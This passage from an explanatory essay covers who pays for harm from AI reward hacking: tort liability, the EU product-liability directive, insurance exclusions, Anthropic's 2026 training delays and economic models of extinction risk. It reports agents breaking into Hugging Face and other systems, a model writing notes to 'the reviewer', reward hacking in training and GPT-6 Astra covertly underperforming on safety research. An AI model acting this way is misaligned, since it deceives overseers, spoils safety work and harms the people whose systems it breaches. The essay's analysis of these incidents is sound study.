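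Tracing harm to the responsible firm can be just as difficult. Hugging Face could not identify the model that had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. If victims identify the responsible firm only one time in four, the firm pays for a quarter of the harm. Courts could correct this by awarding four times the loss in the cases that reach them, provided the firm could pay. Firms may also avoid paying for small losses spread over many people. Few Hugging Face users would sue over the minutes they spent replacing an access token, however large their combined loss. Suing together in a class action can help, but someone has to organise it.

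### Charging for a catastrophe in advance

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants American courts to apply strict liability to the most advanced AI systems. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares developing them to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, where the person responsible pays for injuries even if they took reasonable precautions.

Strict liability alone doesn't solve Shavell's problem, because no company could pay for a catastrophe. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil therefore proposes a form of punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss. A developer that caused a smaller harm would also pay for having risked a much larger one.

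Suppose each year a developer's practices carry a 10% chance of an incident costing $20 million and a one in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million a year. To make the developer take account of that expected cost, a court would have to add $1 billion in punitive damages to the $20 million each time the smaller incident occurred.

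Such an award would face a constitutional challenge. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and this one is 50 times. A court setting the award would also have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. If the true chance were one in a million, the right award would be $100 million.

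These punitive damages could also encourage the wrong precautions. A developer that halved the number of small incidents without making a catastrophe any less likely would halve the damages it expects to pay. Weil would therefore base the award partly on how much preventing the small harm would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, which the court would have to estimate. This adjustment matters for reward hacking because Greenblatt expects companies to remove the frequent hacks while the rare ones become more severe.

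In an article for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that liability handles catastrophic risks badly if no smaller incident is likely to come first. He also concedes that it can't hold a leading developer responsible for the harm that follows when its progress pushes rivals to hurry.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who criticize Weil's approach, see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people. His argument is convincing for harms that occur fairly often and that a company can afford to pay for. For unprecedented disasters, preventive rules seem better, because courts can act only after something has gone wrong.

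### What the European Union's new rules cover

The European Union has extended its strict liability rules to software. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new directive replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It can also cover an older AI system if a later update changes the system substantially.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) requires a claimant to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

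Proving a defect in an AI system could be very hard for an outsider, so the directive helps claimants. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a relevant legal safety requirement or obviously malfunctioned. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

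A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers could hardly argue this about reward hacking in general, but they might argue it about a particular hack. The directive's introductory text weighs against this defense, stating that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected, harmful behavior.

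The main restriction for reward hacking is that only people can claim, and only for certain losses.

| Loss caused by a defective agent | Compensation under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Physical injury | Yes |
| Family photographs with no backup | Yes |
| Family photographs that a free backup restores | Usually none, because there is no financial loss |
| A laptop that a freelancer uses for work and at home | Yes |
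| Files that a freelancer uses for work and at home | No |
| A company's customer database | No |
| Money lost on a bad purchase, with no other damage | No |
| A leak of private information | No, though privacy law may help |

If an agent destroys a business's database, the business therefore has no claim under the directive, though it can still sue for breach of contract or under national negligence law. Hugging Face could not have used the directive for the July breach either, because it is a company and the stolen data was for professional use. Even an individual harmed by OpenAI's research model would have had trouble claiming, because a manufacturer is exempt if it never put the product on the market or into service.

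The directive should most affect robots, medical software and agents sold to consumers. Companies can't use a contract to escape their liability to an injured person, and national laws can't cap it. A firm that sells another developer's agent under its own name also counts as a manufacturer, so both may be liable for the whole loss. When coding agents cause harm, it is mostly to business data, so the directive gives their developers much less reason to reduce reward hacking.

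Governments also have to write the directive into national law before victims can rely on it against a company. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not yet submitted a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier, but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after agents caused harm during testing, before any commercial use. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament are split over bringing the rules back.

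### Contracts and courts

How much a business customer can recover depends mainly on its contract. Software suppliers commonly limit what they will pay, often to the previous year's fees. If a firm pays $12,000 a year for an agent that destroys a $1 million database, a supplier with that limit would pay at most 1.2% of the loss. Some contracts make the customer bear the whole loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the American bank JPMorgan makes the customer bear losses caused by an AI agent.

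In Tsoy's model, these terms needn't make AI less safe, because a customer that bears more of the loss pays a lower fee. But this requires the customer to know the risk. A firm that underestimates how often an agent cheats won't demand a large enough discount, so the developer has less reason to improve the agent. The contract's limits generally don't bind people outside it, since they never agreed to them.

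No court seems to have ruled in 2025 or 2026 on who pays when an autonomous agent damages someone's systems, and no public settlement has set a pattern. The Hugging Face breach could have led to such a ruling, but Hugging Face chose not to sue. Existing law fits these cases badly. Stan (2026) notes in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* that computer-misuse laws assume a human intruder.

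The closest cases are about what AI systems have told people. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay about 800 Canadian dollars to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* mentions a much larger claim by a company called Wolf River against Google. AllMind's *AI is too risky to insure* puts a lawsuit over a false allegation by Google's AI at $110 million. A ruling on a false statement would do little to settle who is liable when an agent deletes data or breaks into a server.

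### The case for making users pay

Perhaps users should pay when they deliberately misuse a model. In the interview with Greenblatt, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that if AI models did what users wanted, within certain limits, the law should perhaps hold users liable for crimes they commit using the models. He noted that a request to find weaknesses in code looks the same whether the user wants to fix the code or attack it. A developer liable for every attack would have a strong reason to refuse both requests, and ordinary people would lose access to the best models.

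This makes economic sense because the user knows what the code is for and can simply choose not to commit the crime. But developers may be better placed to stop some crimes, and many criminals could never pay for the damage they do.

Patel's argument doesn't extend to reward hacking, where the user asks for honest work and the agent cheats. Making users pay for the whole loss would discourage careless deployment, but it would give developers less reason to fix the cause. Splitting the loss makes more sense, with deployers paying when they ignored obvious precautions.

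### Why insurers fear correlated losses

Insurance turns an uncertain loss into a regular payment. It works best when customers suffer losses at different times, because the insurer can then predict its total payouts even though it can't predict who will claim.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million loss. It expects ten claims a year, costing $100 million. If the losses are independent, more than 20 claims will arrive in fewer than one year in 500, so $200 million is enough for almost any year. Premiums provide half of that, and the insurer has to hold another $100 million of its investors' money. If investors want an extra 5% a year for taking this risk, that adds $5,000 per customer to the $100,000 needed for expected claims.

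If all the firms use the same model and always fail together, expected claims are still $100 million a year, but in one year out of a hundred the insurer owes $10 billion. It has to hold $9.9 billion of investors' money, which costs $495,000 per customer. The premium rises from about $105,000 to $595,000, though each firm's own risk hasn't changed. Few firms would pay that to cover an expected loss of $100,000, so the insurer would probably limit or exclude coverage for shared failures.

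Insurers have expressed much the same worry. AllMind, citing the broker Aon, reports an industry warning that insurers can absorb a single $400 million loss but not thousands of claims at once. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a faulty AI camera system that approves an entire defective production run, so one error leads to thousands of identical claims. Insurers also have little historical data for estimating how likely such an event is.

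### Insurers withdraw from some AI losses

For years, ordinary business policies covered many AI losses because they didn't mention AI. That began to change in November 2025, when AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators for permission to restrict their cover, as TechRepublic's *Insurers Scale Back AI Coverage Amid Fears of Billion-Dollar Claims* (2025) reported. According to The Decoder, WR Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to any claim resulting from any use of AI.

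In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three:

- One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation.
- A narrower one removes only personal and advertising injury.
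- The third removes bodily injury and property damage from cover for a firm's products and finished work.

A lawyer told Jergler that by August more insurers were asking state regulators to let them use these forms. The broadest form defines generative AI to include systems that produce code, so it could apply to coding agents. But general liability policies usually don't treat electronic data as property, so a firm with a deleted database would more often turn to its cyber or professional insurance.

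Cyber insurers have been less restrictive. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that most were clarifying their existing wording instead of adding exclusions, though some were discussing exclusions for failures that hit many organisations at once. An agent can also cause a loss that cyber policies were not written for, by misusing access its owner deliberately gave it. Such a loss involves no intruder and perhaps no unauthorised entry, so the insurer may dispute the claim.

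An exclusion leaves more of the loss with the deployer, which should make the deployer more careful if it knows about the exclusion. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risks to insurers, said in Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, that most companies had not bought AI-specific policies and many had lost cover. A firm that wrongly thinks it is insured will be no more careful than before, and it may be unable to pay its victims.

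### Specialist cover and what it might reveal

Several companies now sell insurance for AI failures. Claims Journal names Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL as offering cover for risks such as poor model performance and false outputs. Business Quarter's *Redberry launches liability insurance for AI agents* (2026) describes a British policy, launched in December, whose premium depends on the assessed risk of each deployment.

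Other insurers try to reduce the risk as well as pay for it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) certifies agents against a standard with 51 requirements and has outside testers attack them every quarter. Stan reports that customers of a certified agent also get insurance through Lloyd's of London against the failures the standard is meant to prevent. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a startup that plans to monitor a company's agents, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk.

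Insurance with lower premiums for safer agents could reduce the hack rate by directly rewarding deployers who use them. If premiums don't depend on safety, insurance may raise the hack rate, because an insured firm loses less from an incident.

Few figures for premiums and payout limits are public, so it is hard to tell how much of a severe loss the policies would cover. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) describes AIUC's premise that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage. A policy that paid at most $10 million would leave 95% of such a loss uninsured.

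Published premiums would also help supply the good estimates of severe losses that the break-even formula lacks. If an insurer charged $5,000 a year to cover an agent that performed 100,000 tasks, it would presumably expect severe losses of less than five cents per task. At a hack rate of 1%, that is less than $5 per hack. This estimate would leave out losses above the policy's limit and any shared failures the insurer excluded, so a low premium would not show that an agent was safe for society.

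In a talk that Harvard College (2026) announced for February, Weil planned to propose compulsory insurance, with requirements that grow with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. Shavell's analysis supports compulsory insurance if insurers can observe how careful a firm is and charge accordingly. Otherwise the firm pays the same premium whatever it does, and may take even less care than it would without insurance.

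Requiring insurance against the largest losses could amount to a ban, because insurers might all refuse to sell it. The United States dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power by making reactor operators buy private insurance and share the cost of larger accidents up to a fixed limit. AI developers could form a similar pool, which would give each a reason to monitor the others' safety. The public would still bear any loss above the limit.

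## Anthropic's delays to training in 2026

Liability and insurance can force developers to bear more of the harm their models cause, but developers can also make sacrifices voluntarily. Anthropic gave up training time several times in 2026 to lower its risks. Its safety policy had once required it to pause or delay training if a model's abilities exceeded its safety controls, but Firstpost reported in February that Anthropic had removed this requirement. Anthropic therefore decided for itself how much speed to give up for safety in the later delays.

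### Pausing the riskiest exercises

Some of these decisions dealt directly with reward hacking. In February Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, had begun writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The company threw away three days of reinforcement learning and resumed from a point before the model picked up the habit. In April it stopped changing its training exercises for about a month while it overhauled the system that ran them. It found problems in more than 10% of the exercises, including chances to reward hack and broken tasks, and withdrew those exercises until staff had fixed them.

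A more expensive pause followed the summer's break-ins during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's own incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic stopped its higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks so it could install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. Anthropic says it designed the new monitor so that training would not reward models for evading it. Most of the training had resumed by September 1.

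Pausing particular exercises instead of all training makes sense because exercises that are open to cheating are a known cause of reward hacking, though Anthropic says they are not the only one. In an experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 exercises that it knew were open to cheating. The model learned to pursue reward in many other tasks, and making a task impossible raised its rate of hacking from 37% to 97%.

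Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the changes of pace at OpenAI and Anthropic were "a good first step". But he wanted slowdowns to be predictable and verifiable by outsiders, and he said serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. Anthropic had decided for itself which exercises were too dangerous and when it was safe to resume them.

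### The announcement of November 30

In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that investing in prevention was no longer enough and that developers also had to slow the growth of their models' capabilities.

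On November 30 he announced that Anthropic had, on its own, delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text and other data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers someone would need to copy the model. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on capabilities and efficiency to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens of others indefinitely.

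Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred prompted the training delay. He described its purpose as holding the company "to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The delay might therefore be a precaution against future harm, unlike the summer pause, which followed harm that had already happened. But the summer's events had increased public pressure on developers, so the absence of a new incident doesn't show that Anthropic would have delayed training without those events.

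Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models (the most capable ones) until it improved the filters that detect misuse. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei as saying the filters were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. This pause mainly protects against people who want to use a model for harm, such as criminals planning a cyberattack, and does little about a model that cheats on an honest request. According to the same passage, Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls, a delay that bears more directly on reward hacking.

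Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day waiting period after training any model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei wants legislation to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. He fears a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can understand them.

### What the delays cost

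No one has published an estimate of how much money these delays cost. If the 100 employees work on safety for six weeks, Anthropic gives up 600 person-weeks of skilled work on other things, or about eleven and a half person-years. Many will probably stay longer. About 150 product engineers also spent part of 2026 on security, reliability and privacy, while product teams paused most new features. The closest figure for computing costs comes from OpenAI, where monitoring adds roughly 20%.

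The delay may also shrink Anthropic's lead. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If all progress stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would lose nearly half of a three-month lead, 23% of a six-month lead, or 12% of a 12-month lead. But Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up "some (but far from all) of the delay". Its existing models also remain on sale, so it mainly risks losing the revenue that an earlier successor would have brought in.

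Investors didn't seem alarmed. Anthropic had gone public only 11 days earlier, raising $81 billion in the largest public offering on record, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that its shares jumped on the news. In August, Heath (2026) had found it hard not to imagine a strong market reaction if a listed company had accepted the costs that OpenAI did. One day's share price is weak evidence, since investors may have considered the delay trivial, welcomed the caution or responded to something else. But it does suggest that a developer can announce a modest safety cost without its shares immediately falling.

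### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled how long the measures would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median postponement of only two to three days from the six-week training delay, and considers that estimate slightly too low.

A training delay can set research back by much less than its full length, mainly because research continues in the meantime. Researchers can still test ideas on smaller models and use the best existing model as an assistant. In an invented example, a new model would speed up research by 6%, so a six-week delay would lose 42 × 0.06, or about two and a half days of progress. The loss would be greater if the new model were a much better researcher than the old one, or if the most important experiments needed a full-sized training run.

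A waiting period has more effect because it applies to each new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to calculate the delay to superintelligence.

| Measure | What it postpones | Modeled delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay, once | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for each model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
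| 14-day wait for each model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait for each model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

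All these figures depend on one group's model of how AI will speed up its own development, and Lifland says the uncertainty about the longer wait is high. Even so, they fall far short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had said in September could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock explain that waiting has such a small effect because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

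However, the estimate of two to three days covers only part of what Anthropic hoped to gain. It measures how much later dangerous capabilities arrive, but the stated purpose of the delay was to make the next model safer and harder to steal. If the reassigned staff halved that model's hack rate, the delay could be well worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later. The two or three days would be close to the whole benefit if the staff achieved nothing.

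In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that such waits would delay Anthropic's loss of control by 84 days in total, assuming six more generations of models before that point and no progress during the waits. He thinks a company that may be on track to destroy the world should stop, whatever its rivals do.

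A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone, arguing that if a company thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well under its leadership and only 60% under someone else's, stopping lowers the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. The argument holds only if those estimates are right and the company's decision doesn't change what anyone else does. Stopping would be the better choice if it persuaded rivals or governments to slow down enough to raise the 60% above 80%. A company also has an interest in believing it is more careful than its competitors.

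Lifland agrees with Häggström that the measures fall far short. He doubts that safety researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, and thinks that many years of slowdown would require an agreement with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. This disagreement is about the danger of superintelligence, so a customer worried about faked test results in next year's coding agent could consider the six-week delay worthwhile without taking either side.

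Another commenter wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to use its computers for the later stages of training anyway. Others replied that a false announcement would risk exposure by a whistleblower and lose trust for very little gain. Outsiders can't easily check this, but evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture may be able to, because Anthropic has given them access much like an employee's.

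### When companies trade safety efficiently

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* gives a simple account of such decisions. A developer can make its AI safer by making it less useful, for instance slower, more expensive or released later, but will accept only a limited loss of usefulness. It chooses the measures that reduce risk most for each unit of usefulness lost. One can therefore make AI safer by finding measures that reduce risk as much with less loss of usefulness, or by persuading the developer to accept a larger loss.

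Suppose a developer is willing to give up ten days of progress to prevent severe incidents (the numbers here are invented). Repairing its training exercises would delay progress by six days and prevent nine incidents, better monitoring would use four days and prevent eight, and postponing a launch would use all ten days and prevent five. The developer would choose the repairs and the monitoring, which together would prevent 17 incidents. If engineers found a way to do the repairs in three days, the developer would have three days left for something else.

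The essay first applies the model to a developer that shares safety advocates' concerns but must hurry because of a competitor. Amodei describes Anthropic's position in much the same way. The model also implies that such a developer spends more on safety when it is further ahead, because extra speed is then worth less to it. In practice, a lead is hard to keep because discoveries spread between companies through products, new hires, conversation and hacking.

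The second case is a developer that cares less about the risks but will make concessions up to a certain cost, for example because valuable employees threaten to leave unless it becomes more careful. If those employees understand the risks and can choose the concessions, they will ask for the measures that prevent the most harm at that cost.

The model fails when the developer tries to satisfy people who can't tell which measures work. In the invented example, the public might notice a postponed launch but never hear about repaired exercises. A developer seeking public approval would postpone the launch and prevent five incidents instead of 17, at the same cost. More public pressure might bring only more postponements. Laws that prescribe particular measures can have the same problem, because legislators have to choose the measures in advance and pick ones that inspectors can check.

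A legal limit on the total risk would in principle avoid this by letting the developer choose the cheapest way to comply. But someone would have to measure the risk, and according to the essay, such assessments are likely to be inaccurate.

Both accounts fit parts of Anthropic's behavior. Repairing faulty exercises is unglamorous work that an efficient developer would choose. The training delay is easier for outsiders to notice, and Amodei has said openly that Anthropic's practices should influence other companies, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies usually become much more interested in it.

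This mechanism can spread good practices, but only those that recruits hear about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but notes that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about how much recruits value that practice. He objects more strongly that the race to develop responsible practices also speeds up the race to superintelligence, and that even Anthropic's standards remain "woefully inadequate".

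### Concentrating the cost on dangerous actions

An expensive safety measure can add little to a system's total cost if it is used only on the rare actions that could cause a catastrophe. Suppose an ordinary action by an AI agent costs one cent, and a very thorough check or a slower, more reliable model raises this to a dollar. Applying the measure to every action would multiply the total cost by 100. But if only one action in 1,000 could cause a catastrophe, and only that one gets the expensive treatment, the cost of 1,000 actions rises from $10 to $10.99, or about 10%.

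This weakens the usual objection that a careful developer can't compete with careless ones. Some customers might even pay the higher price themselves. Banks already let only a few trusted employees move large sums and make everyone else submit a request. A firm could restrict its agents the same way.

The saving depends on recognising the dangerous actions. If a cautious filter sends 1% of actions for expensive treatment instead of 0.1%, the total cost almost doubles. A filter that misses dangerous actions is cheaper but prevents fewer losses. If the dangerous 0.1% of actions account for 90% of expected severe losses, and the treatment prevents 90% of the losses from any action it covers, a perfect filter would cut severe losses by 81%. A filter that caught only half of those actions would cut them by about 40%.

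Reward hacking makes dangerous behavior harder to recognize, because a series of harmless-looking steps can lead to a severe incident. The agents that broke into Hugging Face began by leaving notes for one another in a software store. A filter that checked each action separately might have let every note through. Firms would probably do better to control what agents can access, since they can list their databases and payment systems more easily than every way to misuse them.

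Anthropic's pause in reinforcement learning was similarly targeted, stopping the riskiest exercises while other training continued. The pretraining delay holds up the whole next model, so only a larger safety benefit would justify it.

### What safety research produces

A safety budget also pays for research, and AI systems that do part of the work may now affect how much research it buys. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) reports that AI agents at Anthropic reduced ten measurable failures in small models. If this carries over to larger models, developers could do much more safety research without hiring many more people. But an automated researcher has no score to improve when nobody detects the hacks.

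One reason for caution is OpenAI's later report that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the items when the instructions framed a task as safety research, compared with 16% when they did not (*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, November 2026).

At those rates, a developer would need 1.6 times as much of the model's work to complete the same number of items under the safety framing. The earlier formula for the chosen hack rate, which assumes that doubling safety spending halves the rate, gives a rough estimate of the consequences. If all safety spending became less productive by the same proportion, a developer that noticed would spend 26% more and still have a hack rate 26% higher. A developer that didn't notice would spend the same amount and have a rate 60% higher. The real effect would be smaller, because safety budgets also pay for people, monitoring and security.

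Automated safety research will probably be most useful to developers when they can measure its results independently. They should be wary of judging it by how much work the AI systems appear to do.

It is also hard to tell how much past spending has improved safety. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (October 2026) judged that the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. If so, this protection will weaken as models improve, even if developers keep spending the same amount on safety.

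This strengthens the case for delaying a more capable model, since a delay preserves the limits that currently keep the risk low. It also makes the decision in January harder. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security, but if there are few severe incidents, Anthropic couldn't tell from that alone whether the cause was its progress or the models' limits.

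## Economists' calculations of how much to spend against catastrophe

The break-even formula sets a million-dollar loss against the gains from 75,000 other tasks. This works because the tasks continue after the loss. If the worst incident killed everyone or permanently wrecked the economy, no later gains could make up for it, nobody could collect damages, and no insurer would be left to pay. People also couldn't learn how often extinction happens by counting cases. A small yearly risk becomes large if people keep taking it. With a 1% chance of extinction each year, humanity has a 67% chance of surviving 40 years.

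Economists can still multiply such a loss by its probability, but they must first put a value on it. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has estimated that value in two papers, using what people will pay to reduce their own risk of dying.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that a journal published the following year, asks how long a society should run an AI that makes it rich quickly but might kill everyone. In the simplest model, consumption per person grows at a rate g of 10% a year while the AI runs, and each year carries the same chance of extinction, δ. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

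δv < g.

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v, the ratio of the two, is about 6. If the yearly risk is 2%, the expected loss from another year of running the AI is worth 2% × 6 = 12% of consumption. That is more than the 10% the year adds, so society should never start the AI. If the risk is 1%, the expected loss is only 6%, and society should start it.

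It should also stop at some point, because life becomes more valuable as people get richer. At a 1% risk, it should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, the number economists use to describe how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and v rises slowly. Consumption has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10. That takes 40 years, and people accept a one-in-three chance of extinction during that time.

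When γ is 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much well-being as the one before. Well-being is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's. It is 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles, and always below 7. The value of a year of life is then 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. Society stops the AI at that point, after four and a half years, having taken a 4% risk.

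Someone who consumes half the American average has a v of only 2.5 under the second rule. For that person, the 2% risk from another year is equivalent to losing 5% of consumption, while the year brings a gain of 10%, so the gamble looks attractive. People in poor countries might therefore want to run an AI that Americans would shut down, even though everyone would face the same risk.

### Why longer lives change the answer

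Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone at once or delivers its benefits from then on. The table gives the highest risk that people should accept.

| How quickly extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
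| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, even infinite riches justify only a 7.1% risk. They would raise well-being from 6 to 7, so people whose consumption would otherwise stay constant should accept a risk of up to one in seven. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring part of that improvement anyway, which halves the limit to one in fourteen, or 7.1%.

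Longer lives make much more difference, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones supposes that AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. People in the model discount the future by 1% a year for impatience plus the death rate, so their total discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5%. That alone makes the rest of their lives worth a third more, and they should accept up to a 25% chance of dying now to get it.

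Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, because there is more to lose. If AI does lengthen lives, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%. Part of that rise comes from assuming a constant birth rate, which means that longer lives also make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, Jones finds an acceptable risk of 50%.

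The model compares only taking the gamble now with never taking it, so these results don't support rushing ahead. Jones points out that it may be better to delay until safety research has lowered the risk. People who waited ten years for a much safer AI would still get most of the extra lifespan.

### What share of GDP to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. Jones starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States reduced economic activity by nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. American agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of dying is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year's GDP per person, or roughly 5% of GDP a year when spread over 20 years. This is what people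 would pay to remove the whole risk, so the amount to spend also depends on how much of the risk the spending would remove.

In Jones's main example, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction, which either happens or doesn't after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, and each further dollar would remove less than the last. Jones assumes that people care only about themselves and finds that they should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%.

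| Change to the main example | Share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen values, including risks from zero to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, usually because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it.

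The 15.8% comes from an equation that balances the cost of another dollar against the lives it might save. If s is the share of GDP spent, the equation is

e^(6.93s) = 6.93 × 0.005 × 122 × (1 − s)².

The 6.93 measures how quickly ten years of spending reduces the risk, and 0.005 is the part of the risk that spending can remove. The 122 is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption and adjusted for the ten-year wait. The last term reflects that giving up consumption hurts more when people have less left. When s is 0.158, both sides equal about 3.0.

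The equation balances, but the March 2025 version of the paper seems to mix up its units. It values life in years of consumption but counts a ten-year sacrifice as if it lasted one year. In dollars, someone who consumes $56,000 a year would give up about $88,000 over the decade to lower their chance of dying by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000.

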